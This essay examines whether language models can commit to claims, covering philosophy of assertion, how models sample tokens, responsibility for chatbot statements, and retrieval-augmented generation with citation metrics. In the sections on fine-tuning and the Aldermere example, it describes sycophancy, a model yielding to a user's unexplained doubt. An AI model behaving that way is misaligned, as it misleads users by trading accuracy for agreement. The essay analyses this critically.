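# Can a language model commit to a claim? Retrieval, citation, calibration, consistency and the recording of claims

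## What it means to commit to a claim, and how a language model produces one

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting each piece from the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and much of what they write has the form of an assertion, which presents a statement to someone as true. When a person asserts something, listeners expect that person to have grounds for it, to stand by it, to withdraw it if given good reason and to answer for it if it is false. Philosophers call these obligations a commitment. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether a language model can take on a commitment, or whether engineers can build a system around the model that does the same job.

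### What a speaker takes on by asserting

In the early 1900s, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce compared assertion to swearing an affidavit before a magistrate, which makes a person liable to a penalty if the statement is false. Peirce thought everyday assertion works the same way, with smaller and vaguer stakes. A speaker who proves wrong loses some reputation for truthfulness, and this risk gives the listener a reason to believe. *Peirce on Assertion, Speech Acts, and Taking Responsibility* quotes his contrasting example, the polite formula "I am perfectly delighted to see you", which nobody relies on because there is no penalty for saying it falsely.

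In Robert Brandom's 1983 account, a speaker who asserts something takes on a duty to justify it when someone properly challenges it, and also licenses others to repeat it and to refer any challenge back to the original speaker. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, argues that Peirce's penalties cannot produce that duty on their own. A detective who declares, "I'll eat my hat if Smith isn't guilty," can respond to a request for reasons by telling everyone to wait and see, and may lose no credibility by it. Someone who flatly asserts that Smith is guilty cannot put off the request in this way.

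In *The definition of assertion*, Marsili (2024) holds that people who assert a claim present it as true, can be blamed if it is false, and have a duty to defend it. Marsili shows that the liability to blame and the duty to defend can each occur without the other. A debater who argues for an absurd thesis has to defend it but can't be blamed if it is false. Someone who guesses aloud that two absent colleagues are having an affair doesn't have to answer "How do you know?", but deserves blame if the guess was malicious.

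A speaker can commit to a claim without believing it. *Commitments, beliefs and expectations in conversation* (Van der Leer, 2026) gives the example of a market trader in Marrakech who names a price of 100 dirham as an opening bid. Neither the trader nor the customer believes that the souvenir costs that much, yet the trader has apparently asserted it. Commitment is a convenient standard for a machine because commitments, unlike beliefs, are public. We can check whether a program's statements come with grounds and stay consistent from one turn to the next without settling whether the program has beliefs.

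*Assertoric Commitments* (Kissine, 2008) raises an objection to making reasons part of the definition. A speaker who calls John a liar, admits to being unable to say why, and offers to bet their life on it seems to make an assertion with no reasons behind it. Brandom replies that such cases make sense only as exceptions within a practice where speakers can usually back up what they say. Kissine finds this reply too loose because, if an unstated warrant is enough, it is hard to explain why an ironic "lovely weather" in the pouring rain is not also an assertion. Kissine may be right, but this dispute is about what the word "assertion" covers. To judge a machine, we need only accept that listeners may fairly ask for reasons from a source they rely on.

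### Hamblin's commitment store

In *Fallacies* (1970), the Australian logician Charles Hamblin described a dialogue between two players, White and Black. Each has a commitment store, which is a public list of what that player has asserted and not withdrawn. *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* (Walton, 2011) sets out the moves the players can make.

- "Assertion A" puts A into the speaker's store.
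- "No commitment A" takes it out again.
- "Why A?" asks the other player for an argument. That player must assert A again, withdraw A, or offer premises from which A follows.
- "Resolve A" goes to a player whose store holds both A and its negation. The player has to drop one of them.

A claim also enters a player's store when the player agrees to it, or says other things from which it clearly follows. Unlike a transcript, which only grows, the store shrinks each time a player withdraws something. Programmers have since put games of this kind into software. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) does this for medical consultations.

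Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, points out that Hamblin's lax rules on withdrawal let both players retract forever. A player can grant a premise, watch the other build an argument on it, and then take it back. Forbidding retraction would be worse, since no dispute could end without somebody giving something up. Krabbe's remedy is to attach consequences to retraction. In his example, Peter claims that the skating weather will hold because John says that the almanac says so. Olga asks why the almanac should count as a reason, and Peter withdraws his appeal to it. By Krabbe's rule, he must also withdraw his appeal to John, which gave his claim no support without the almanac, and any reasons he had offered in the almanac's favour.

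Peter keeps the forecast, though, and defends it with weather reports. Without them, the forecast would stay in his store unsupported until Olga asked "Why?" again. That may be acceptable in a debate between two alert players, but it is too lenient for a source of information, because the reader may have left with the unsupported conclusion and never ask again. A source that retracts a factual claim therefore also has to retract every conclusion that has lost its only support.

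### Five requirements

These accounts yield five requirements for committing to a claim.

1. The claim has grounds that can be shown. This is Brandom's duty to justify and the point of Hamblin's "Why A?".
2. Its wording matches how likely it is to be true. "The buffet is open" is a stronger statement than "I believe that the buffet is open", to take a pair that van der Leer discusses, and a speaker with weak evidence should choose the weaker one.
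3. The speaker keeps the claim, and reasons from it, while nothing counts against it. A promise to be home by noon lapses at noon; the commitment that comes with an assertion has no such date and lasts until the speaker retracts.
4. The speaker withdraws the claim, with whatever rested on it, when good reason arrives.
5. Someone answers for the claim if it is false. The word is "someone" because a newspaper can answer for its reporter, and a company might answer for its program.

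Commitment involves both keeping a claim and withdrawing it when there is good reason to, so it matters what counts as a good reason. For Brandom, a proper challenge is an incompatible claim with equal title to belief, which excludes a bare "Are you sure?". Marsili thinks "Is that true?" is a good challenge and calls for an answer. On either view, a speaker who can point to adequate grounds has answered the challenge and need not withdraw. Hamblin's rules would still allow withdrawal at that point, but Shapiro notes that a speaker who asserts lightly and retracts whenever challenged may lose the authority that made the assertions worth hearing.

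### How a model produces a statement

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how a model generates each token. The tokens so far determine the model's internal state, the state determines a score for every possible next token, and a selection rule picks one. That token is added to the sequence, and the process repeats.

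The scores come from training. Developers show the model an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. In the process the model acquires parametric memory, meaning what it can state from its weights without consulting a document. It usually retains a fact that appears in thousands of documents well, but may retain hardly anything of a fact from a single local history. It can produce a fluent sentence in both cases. A false or unsupported sentence that the model presents as fact is a hallucination. Researchers count hallucinations in different ways, so a rate from one study means little without that study's definition.

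Selection usually involves chance. If $s_w$ is the score of token $w$, the program draws that token with probability

$$p(w)=\frac{e^{s_w/T}}{\sum_v e^{s_v/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all possible tokens and $T$, the temperature, is a setting that controls how adventurous the draw is. Suppose that a year is a single token, and that after the words "The bridge opened in" the model gives 1931 a probability of 0.60 and 1936 a probability of 0.25 at $T = 1$, with the remainder spread thinly over fifteen other years. Halving the temperature squares these numbers and rescales them, so 1931 now comes up about 85 times in 100 and 1936 about 15 times. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks 1931. Whichever year comes up, the sentence reads equally flat, and later sentences build on it. Nor does anything guarantee that 0.60 is the share of such statements that are true.

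After this first training, developers usually fine-tune the model on human preferences. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. This makes the model far more useful. Because people tend to like answers that agree with them, it can also teach the model sycophancy, which is moving towards what the user seems to believe without being given a reason.

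The model's weights stay fixed during a conversation. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model keeps no state between calls, and that the chat interface makes the conversation seem continuous by feeding the earlier turns back in or by maintaining a separate memory. Servers often save intermediate results to avoid computing them twice, but those results follow from the same tokens and add no information.

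Shkolnikov shows what this implies with a guessing game. A user asks a model to choose a secret number between 1 and 10 and to reply only "DONE". The user runs the game many times at temperature zero up to the last question, then raises the temperature and asks for the number. Different runs may give different numbers, although the model's state was identical in all of them until that final answer, so the state cannot have contained a different number for each run.

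Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, ran a related test on 17 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. They told each model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and asked, in separate trials, "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on. If the number is fixed before the question, the ten probabilities of a "yes" must add up to one. For 11 of the 17 models the total was below 0.05, because the models nearly always answered "no". Three came close to one, including a version of GPT-4o at 1.085, but that looks like luck, because the same version's total was 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and 0.08 with twenty. Newer models may do better.

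A model can more easily stay consistent with a claim made in conversation than with a secret number, because the claim's words stay in the text that the model re-reads. But it may still contradict itself when the words are there. In a second game, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o think of an object and answer up to 250 comparisons, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. The model contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games. When the experimenters named the object at each step and supplied the correct rankings, it still did so in 145. Huang and colleagues conclude that the main problem is the lack of a stable hidden object, but this is hard to accept when so many failures remained after the object was named.

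So no step in the process keeps a commitment store by itself. Training and fine-tuning leave general tendencies in the weights, which are the same for every conversation and can't record what the model told a particular user. The scores rank tokens rather than claims. The draw picks a token, but the finished sentence doesn't show how close the scores of the other tokens were. The transcript is the closest thing to a commitment store, but it contains everyone's words and doesn't mark which claims have been withdrawn. A model may well work out which claims still stand each time it reads the transcript, but it has to do so again at every turn, and there is no list for the user to inspect.

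### One date over four turns

An invented conversation shows how the requirements apply in practice. A user asks about the bridge at Aldermere, an imaginary town. The model answers that the bridge is steel and opened in 1931, and it cites a county history for both facts. The user replies, "I don't think that's right," and gives no reason. The user then asks whether the bridge is older than the railway station, which opened in 1934, and the model concludes that it is. Finally, the user pastes in a correction from the publisher of the county history, which says that work on the bridge began in 1931 and the bridge opened in 1936.

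| | Date and source given | Doubt without a reason | Conclusion about the station | Correction arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Cite a passage that does give 1931 | Point to the passage again | Show the step: 1931 is before 1934 | Cite the correction in place of the old passage |
| Wording | As firm as one county history warrants | As firm as before | No firmer than the date beneath it | As firm as a publisher's correction warrants |
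| Keeping | Treat 1931 as a standing claim | Keep 1931 | Reason from 1931 | Keep "steel bridge", which the correction leaves alone |
| Withdrawal | Nothing to withdraw | Nothing to withdraw | Nothing to withdraw yet | Withdraw 1931 and "older than the station" |
| Answering for it | An identifiable party stands behind the date | That party remains answerable | It also answers for the inference, which the history does not contain | It answers for the error and for any harm that followed |

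The user's doubt in the second turn is a test of sycophancy. The user's words enter the token history and change the scores whether or not they carry evidence, and preference training may have made an apology the more likely continuation. But holding firm is not always right. If the user were the county archivist, even an unexplained doubt would be some evidence, so slightly softer wording would be fair.

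The correction requires more than a new date. The user has not mentioned the station again, so the model must infer, unprompted, that its earlier conclusion has lost its support and that the station is the older of the two. Hamblin's players would strike two entries from the store and add the new ones. The model instead has a transcript in which 1931, 1936 and "older than the station" all still appear. *Lost with a Map* (2026), which studies how eight models handle changed details in dialogues about services, distinguishes a value's correctness from its representation in the model, since a value that is no longer correct may still be represented at the place where it entered the conversation.

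Some philosophers hold that a language model cannot commit to a claim, however this machinery is arranged, because it is not the kind of thing that can answer for what it says. Advocates of retrieval want the model to fetch documents for each question, then answer from them and cite them, so that readers can check the basis for the answer. Others want the model to claim only what it is confident of, and to state how confident it is. Proponents of consistency training would train it to give the same answer when inputs differ only in something irrelevant, such as a user expressing doubt without giving a reason. Some would keep the record of claims outside the model, in a commitment store that other software maintains and checks.

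## The view that a language model cannot commit to what it says

Several philosophers argue that a language model cannot commit to a claim because it cannot assert anything. They accept that it produces sentences that look like assertions, and most accept that people learn from those sentences. They variously think it lacks a concern for truth, something to lose, an understanding of other minds, or respect for the person it is talking to. If one of them is right, better sources could make a model far more useful without making it any more committed to what it says.

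### Indifference to truth

In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue that ChatGPT produces bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They call this soft bullshit, and call it hard bullshit if it also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit. They suggest more tentatively that it also produces hard bullshit, if its design is enough to give it intentions, because its designers built it to seem concerned with truth. They object to calling its errors "hallucinations" because the word suggests a system that is trying to see the world and failing.

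As an argument about commitment, this becomes:

1. Designers build a language model to produce humanlike text, and not to represent the world accurately.
2. So the model has no concern for whether its statements are true.
3. Nobody can commit to a claim without caring whether it is true.
4. So a language model cannot commit to a claim.

Hicks and colleagues defend the first two steps, but the conclusion about commitment also needs the third, which is false of people. A car dealer who says that a car has had one careful owner, without knowing or caring whether this is true, has still made a commitment. The buyer can ask for grounds, and can complain if the car turns out to have had a second owner. Bullshit is objectionable largely because the speaker takes on the obligations of an assertion and then neglects them. In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) thinks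 that the label may even be too generous for language models, because a human bullshitter at least knows that truth ought to govern what people assert.

The claim about design fits a model that has only learned to predict the next token. Whether it fits a fine-tuned model depends on what the developers reward. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, imagines a politician called Boris Frump, whom half the public loves and half hates. A raw model might be equally likely to continue "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or an obscenity. If developers then fine-tune it with raters who favour neutral answers, it will produce "a well-known politician". Shanahan argues that the model is still predicting text, but now text that raters would approve of.

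Raters can approve of false answers, as sycophancy shows. But if they check each answer against a source and mark it down when the source doesn't support it, training favours statements because they have support. The model's output then comes to depend on the facts, at least where the sources are accurate, even if the model doesn't care about truth.

After such training, the charge of soft bullshit holds only if "concern for truth" means caring about truth. In that sense, the charge would apply equally to a model that was never wrong, so it would not help a reader judge how far to trust a model. If "concern" means that the output depends on the truth, models can have it to different degrees, which researchers can measure. The argument then applies to two of the five requirements for commitment, showing grounds and matching the wording to the likelihood of truth, and both are engineering problems.

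### Nothing to lose

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) accept that training can change what a model's outputs are for. Their argument depends on what happens to a speaker who gets things wrong.

1. To assert, a speaker must produce outputs whose function is to describe, and must be open to sanction by those it deals with.
2. A speaker is open to sanction only if others keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to their doing so, and losing credibility is bad for it.
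3. Nothing is good or bad for a current language model.
4. So a current language model cannot assert.

A model that has only been pretrained fails even the test of function, because the only function of its outputs is to be probable continuations. Fine-tuning for correctness, or for groundedness (staying with what sources support), may give them the function of being true or informative. Such a model may also come close to being open to sanction. Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots* that Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can track how reliable a chatbot is, and that human ratings during fine-tuning shape its later behaviour.

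On this view, a language model cannot commit to what it says because losing credibility does it no harm. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its credibility and it responds, yet nobody would say that they had punished it, or that it had asserted anything about the temperature. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something for anything to be bad for it.

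Better grounding would therefore still not commit a model to what it says. If engineers perfected the model from the Aldermere conversation, so that it never gave a date without a supporting passage, they would improve its outputs and its track record but would not give it anything to lose. If the county history then turned out to be wrong about 1931, the user would trust the model less and its developers might retrain it, which is roughly what happens to the thermometer. Peirce thought that a speaker's risk gives the listener a reason to believe. The citation gives the listener a different reason, which is the credibility of the county history. A forum post, *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues from the reader's side that anyone who asserts a claim in public should stake some reputation on it.

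The argument requires a sanction to be bad for the one who receives it, perhaps because the threat makes speakers careful. In that case, a system that is careful because of its training already has what the threat was supposed to produce. Another reason may be that a sanction gives the person who relied on the claim someone to complain to who has to take the complaint seriously. Retraining the model does nothing for a user who has had "1931" engraved on a plaque. This second explanation seems better, and it makes the argument one about answering for a claim. The argument then leaves the other four requirements to engineering. It doesn't settle the fifth either, because someone other than the model could answer for the claim.

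### Missing capacities

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen makes an argument about causation and takes no stand on whether models are conscious or have intentions.

1. A system that starts without causal assumptions cannot learn what causes what from statistics alone.
2. A language model is a system of this kind.
3. To understand other minds is to have a theory of what beliefs, desires and other mental states cause.
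4. To assert something is to intend to cause a belief in the listener, by way of the listener's recognising that intention.
5. So a language model cannot assert.

The first premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia, in Spain, for the years 1600 to 1836. A day was 71% more likely to be wet if the church had held prayers for rain within the past month. In symbols, $P(\text{rain}\mid\text{prayer})>P(\text{rain})$. It does not follow that

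$$P(\text{rain}\mid do(\text{prayer}))>P(\text{rain})$$

where $do(\text{prayer})$ means that somebody steps in and makes the prayer happen, whatever the weather has been. The economists who studied the records think that drought explains both. A long dry spell in Murcia tends to end in rain, and it also makes people pray. The figures on their own would fit either story. Tiehen holds that a language model only ever learns associations of this sort, in its case between words, and so never reaches causes, including the mental causes of what people do.

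The argument is weakest where it moves from rainfall figures to text. A model's training text contains the correlation, but it also contains the economists' explanation and reports of many experiments in which people intervened. Pearl's point about bare statistics therefore doesn't settle whether a model can acquire causal understanding from what people have written about causes. Developers can also train a model by letting it run programs and observe the results, which gives it interventions of its own. Tiehen acknowledges that some researchers reject Pearl's view of these models, but assumes that view to see what follows.

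Test results also challenge this view. One researcher found that in June 2023 GPT-4 matched six-year-olds on stories about characters with false beliefs. Another team gave it questions about beliefs nested six levels deep, such as "I know that you believe that I want...", and it answered 93% correctly, compared with 82% for human adults. Tiehen replies that a model could do this by learning how words such as "belief" and "want" are used in text, without representing the mental states they refer to. High scores alone cannot rule this out.

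The premise about intending to cause a belief, though, matters most for the question of commitment. It comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, and Tiehen concedes that people with a different account of assertion may be able to reject it. Peirce and Brandom both have different accounts. A witness who doesn't care whether the jury believes them has still testified, and is still liable for perjury. So Tiehen's argument may show that models cannot assert in Grice's sense, but it does not directly concern any of the five requirements.

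Almotahari's own argument is about how speakers treat each other.

1. To assert, in the strict sense, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge as people do when a conversation goes well, which is by cooperating.
2. Cooperating requires discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the listener wants from the conversation and to act on it.
3. If a language model had discursive respect for us, we would owe it the same in return.
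4. We owe it nothing of the kind.
5. So a language model lacks discursive respect and cannot assert.

You owe a friend an explanation or an apology if you walk away while they are mid-sentence, but you owe a chatbot nothing if you close the browser tab while it is responding. Almotahari traces the obligation between people to fairness, since conversation is a joint project and someone who enjoys another's consideration without returning it is free riding. Almotahari suggests that a chatbot has no such claim on us because it isn't vulnerable in the right way, as nobody can make it feel small.

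But we owe something to a partner in a joint project only if the partner does its share and is the kind of thing that we can wrong. The example of the closed tab shows that we cannot wrong a chatbot, though it might still do its share by weighing what the user wants to know and answering relevantly and truthfully. Almotahari replies that any disposition that could take the place of respect would also create a claim to respect in return. This seems to conflate helping the listener to learn with giving the speaker a right to decent treatment. Almotahari accepts that a reliable enough model could pass on knowledge by signalling, roughly as macaques do, but holds that it could not give its word.

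Almotahari therefore ends up close to Butlin and Viebahn, treating the model as a speaker that nothing can hurt. This again bears on who stands behind the claim. Engineers still have to work out whether the model has grounds for its claims, words them suitably, keeps them and withdraws them when it should.

### Partial speakers and larger systems

Williams and Bayne think that such objections prove less than they seem to, because the capacities behind assertion come in degrees. A toddler who is asked what they did today may answer "Zoo!" The toddler has some grasp of the word, of what other people know and of the rules of conversation, but less than an adult has. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, and they put chatbots in the same category, with a different mix of strengths. Chatbots defend what they have said, explain their reasons, avoid blatant contradiction and retract claims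 when shown to be wrong. They do this imperfectly, but well enough to impress Williams and Bayne. The self-cleaning thermometer does none of this. If it did, they say, it would be less obvious that it failed to make even proto-assertions.

This is a good reply to arguments about understanding and theory of mind, where a partial capacity is worth something, but it helps less with answering for a claim. Few people would take a toddler's word that the stove is off, and a parent makes up for whatever the toddler cannot yet do. People do take a chatbot's word, and calling the chatbot partly answerable leaves open who is answerable for the rest.

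In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton sharply distinguishes norm-sensitive systems from norm-responsible speakers, where Williams and Bayne see a difference of degree. A norm-sensitive system adjusts its behaviour to fit the rules of conversation. A norm-responsible speaker also recognises those rules as binding, takes responsibility for its claims and is open to blame. Leighton's example is a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia, accepts a user's correction to Canberra, and may say Sydney again in the next conversation. The model responded to the rule about correcting errors without being bound by the correction. Leighton thinks that neither memory across conversations nor chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, changes this. Both give the model more text to work from, but it doesn't treat its earlier conclusions as commitments it has to defend, revise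 or retract.

Leighton calls this a conceptual difference that better training will not remove, but also describes it as a gap in architecture, "the lack of stable, binding mechanisms" for regulating commitments, and limits the claim to current designs. These are separate problems. A system is bad at keeping and withdrawing claims if nothing carries them from one conversation to the next or makes it resolve contradictions between conversations, and engineers can try to build the missing mechanisms. They may be unable to fix the problem if it is that the system has no self to recognise the claims as its own, but that matters mainly for deciding who can be blamed.

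The missing mechanism could also be outside the model. Shanahan distinguishes the bare model, which only predicts text, from the system that contains it. Shanahan thinks that saying the bare model knows something is a figure of speech, like saying that Wikipedia knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda. In Shanahan's view, something can have beliefs about the world only if it can update them in light of evidence. A system that regularly consulted trustworthy sources and corrected its model to match would be a better candidate, though Shanahan warns that it would still be very unlike a person. Shanahan is writing about belief, but the distinction applies more easily to commitment, because we can check publicly whether a system shows its grounds and retracts its errors. Finding out whether the model alone has anything like a belief would require experiments on its internal states.

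Some of the disagreement is about the word "assertion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates normative accounts, which make norms essential to asserting, from descriptive ones, and a chatbot can count as asserting on one account but not on another. Marsili's *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI* argues for accepting that machine statements satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which explains why people feel both that models can assert and that they can't. Marsili's earlier work separated the duty to defend a claim from liability to blame for it. A chatbot could do much to defend a claim while nobody took the blame for it. That combination is risky for listeners, because a fluent defence makes a claim more persuasive whether or not anyone is accountable for it.

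### Who answers for a chatbot's claim

If the model cannot answer for what it says, perhaps it speaks for someone who can. Williams and Bayne trace this idea to the philosopher Philip Nickel, who in 2013 compared machine speech to the speech of an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but her father is responsible for the request. Philosophers use the term "proxy assertion" for cases where one party asserts something through another in this way.

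Some uses of language models fit the description. A police department might endorse a system's output in advance and let it issue traffic fines. A user who sends an email drafted by a chatbot has asserted its contents. But in the Aldermere conversation the user is the listener, so they can hardly answer to themselves for the date. The company that runs the chatbot has never seen the sentence and presumably has no view about the bridge. Williams and Bayne conclude that with a general-purpose chatbot there is usually no clear candidate for the person behind the proxy.

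They also take up a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. Some proxies only read out a script, and the assertion belongs entirely to whoever wrote it. Others, such as a spokesperson who can improvise, make their own assertions about what their employer thinks and can be sanctioned for getting it wrong. A chatbot composes its own answers, so it does more than read a script. But if Butlin and Viebahn are right that it cannot be sanctioned, it cannot be a spokesperson either.

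Mallory (2023) argues in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless, and that users join in a make-believe in which it means something. They can still learn from it, just as someone can learn where the town of Crotone is from hearing that it lies on the arch of the Italian boot. Williams and Bayne object that, on this view, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop for make-believe. The view also leaves a problem for a listener who needs someone to answer for a claim, because a make-believe speaker can be held liable only within the make-believe.

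In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr accepts the proxy model for simple transactions but denies that it works for conversation. Someone who tells a friend that the bank opens on Sundays owes it to that friend in particular to be right and to have a reason. Löhr imagines Alexa 2.0, a home assistant that keeps learning after its owner buys it. The owner tells it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. Löhr argues that Amazon would be responsible if Alexa made racist remarks, if the owner ordered chocolate and received socks, or if the device still kept failing after months of learning. But Amazon isn't responsible for the oven, because it neither controlled nor could have predicted the mistake, had warned that Alexa would need time to learn, and can't find out why the mistake happened. The owner then has a complaint but nobody to address it to, which Löhr calls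 a speech act responsibility gap. Löhr would rather broaden our notion of responsibility to include the chatbot than say that the chatbot doesn't speak.

The example depends heavily on Alexa's learning at home. An ordinary chatbot's weights don't change as it talks to a user, and the company that made it chose when to stop training and release it. The company cannot foresee that its chatbot will give the wrong date for a particular bridge, but it can estimate how often the chatbot will be wrong. Insurers rely on such estimates when they accept liability for fires they neither start nor foresee.

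Löhr's own definition allows for this, since a new law can bridge a responsibility gap by making someone accountable. A contract might do the same. A company that promised to compensate users for false statements would accept something close to Peirce's penalty, whether or not it counted as having made the assertion.

Without such an arrangement, responsibility tends to be split among several parties. Leighton holds developers responsible for training and for disclosing known limitations, deployers for where they use the model and with what safeguards, and users for how much they check. This division is sensible, but it makes each party responsible only for its own choices. The date may be wrong even if all three chose reasonably, and the user with the plaque then has no one to hold responsible for the error. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* describes how hard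 it is to hold either the systems or their makers responsible. To meet the fifth requirement, an identifiable party has to accept liability for the claims themselves.

Compensation is only part of what a speaker owes. The user may also want to know why the model said 1931, and Löhr is right that a company often cannot tell them. To explain the answer, the company would need a record of what the model claimed and on what grounds, and some assurance that the model relied on those grounds when it produced the answer.

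## The view that claims should rest on retrieved and cited sources

A reader who can check a claim against its source doesn't have to trust whoever passed the claim on. Advocates of retrieval therefore want language models to give sources that readers can check. Suppose the model in the Aldermere conversation gives 1931 and links to the page of the county history that contains the date. The reader can open the page, so it matters much less whether the model cares about truth or has anything to lose. In Brandom's terms, the model refers any challenge back to the historian, who can answer for the date in a way that the model can't.

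Retrieval also helps with obscure facts, where parametric memory is weakest, because a document collection can store them as reliably as famous ones. Documents are easier to correct than weights. When a publisher issues a correction, an engineer can replace the old page, and the model can use the new one in its next answer without retraining. Not every reader has to check every link, because a few who do will soon expose a model that habitually cites pages that don't contain its claims.

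All this depends on citation support, which means that the cited passage backs the statement. Support doesn't require that the model used the passage to produce the statement, which a reader can't check by opening the link. So the view needs a way to make models cite passages that back what they write, and to measure how often they do.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for a question and the model answers from them. With a step for citations added, it goes like this:

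1. Index the documents. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. An encoder, itself a small language model, turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects what the passage is about.
2. Retrieve. A second encoder turns the question into a vector, and the system picks the few passages whose vectors match it best.
3. Place the passages in context, which means adding them to the text that the model reads before it answers.
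4. Generate the answer, token by token.
5. Cite. The 2020 system didn't do this. Later ones number the passages and instruct the model to put the right number after each sentence.

The retriever gives each passage $z$ a probability $p(z\mid x)$ for the question $x$, which is higher the better the vectors match. The probability of an answer $y$ is then

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z}p(z\mid x)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x,z,y_{<i})$$

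where the sum runs over the retrieved passages and $y_i$ is the answer's $i$-th token. The product is the probability that the model writes the whole answer with passage $z$ in front of it. The sum weights each passage by how well it matched the question.

Suppose the system retrieves the county history with probability 0.7 and a walking guide with probability 0.3. Given the history, the model answers "1931" with probability 0.9. The guide gives no date, so the model relies on parametric memory and answers "1931" with probability 0.2. The total probability of answering "1931" is $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.2=0.69$, and 0.06 of that comes from cases where the retrieved passage doesn't contain the date.

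In the experiments, the system was right 11.8% of the time on one set of questions when no retrieved passage contained the answer, because it could use parametric memory or clues in the passages. Such answers are useful, but they are harder for a user to check because the passages don't contain them. Retrieval made the output more accurate overall. When evaluators compared 452 pairs of quiz clues, they judged the RAG version more factual in 42.7% of cases and the version from a model without retrieval more factual in 7.1%.

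Newer systems usually put all the passages in context together, so the model can combine them. Some are search agents, in which the model decides what to search for and can search again after reading the results.

### When a passage supports a statement

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a test that many later measures build on. A system produces a sentence $s$ at time $t$ and points to parts $P$ of a collection of documents. The sentence is "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary listener would agree, with a level of confidence that the evaluator chooses, that "According to $P$, $s$". The time matters because the meaning of some sentences, such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", depends on when they are produced.

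The sentence also has to make sense on its own, so evaluators first add any missing context from the conversation. If a user asks how old Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old", they test "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A passage that gives his date of birth and the album's release date is enough to support this, because the listener can do the arithmetic.

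The Aldermere date passes this test because the old edition of the county history says the bridge opened in 1931, even though the publisher has since corrected the date. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the source's quality and the statement's truth to other measures.

Researchers need to automate such a test to apply it to thousands of answers. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) does this in a benchmark called ALCE. The benchmark uses an entailment model, which takes a passage and a sentence and predicts whether the sentence follows from the passage. It then calculates two scores from these predictions.

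- Citation recall is the share of sentences that have at least one citation and that follow from their cited passages taken together.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that earn a 1. A citation earns a 1 if its sentence has full support and the citation is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the sentence's other citations support it without help.

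Here is an answer about Aldermere with three sentences and four citations.

| Sentence | Cited passage | Does the passage support it alone? | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge at Aldermere opened in 1931. | County history: a steel bridge, opened in 1931 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| | Walking guide: a footpath crosses the bridge | No, and the history suffices without it | | 0 |
| It is older than the railway station. | Station leaflet: the station opened in 1934 | No | 0 | 0 |
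| It is a steel bridge. | County history | Yes | 1 | 1 |

Recall is $2/3$ and precision is $2/4$. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) combines the two into a single score, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times\frac12\times\frac23}{\frac12+\frac23}=\frac47\approx0.57$$

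If the model also cited the county history for the second sentence, recall would rise to 1 and precision to $4/5$. Neither passage alone shows that the bridge is older than the station, but the two together do, so both citations count. Even with perfect recall, the answer would still give the wrong year.

ALCE therefore scores correctness separately. Without that score, a system could get almost perfect results by copying the start of the first passage it retrieves and citing it, even though this answers very little of the question. The entailment model used to score citations agreed with human annotators on recall 85.1% of the time and on precision 77.6% of the time, but it can't detect partial support.

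### Choosing the evidence before, during or after writing

Gao and colleagues used these scores to compare two ways of citing with a 2023 version of ChatGPT. In one, the model was given five passages and cited them as it wrote. In the other, it answered without any passages, and a retriever then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. On ambiguous factual questions, citation recall was 73.6% for citing while writing and 26.7% for citing afterwards. On questions that needed a longer explanation, recall was 51.1% and 15.5%.

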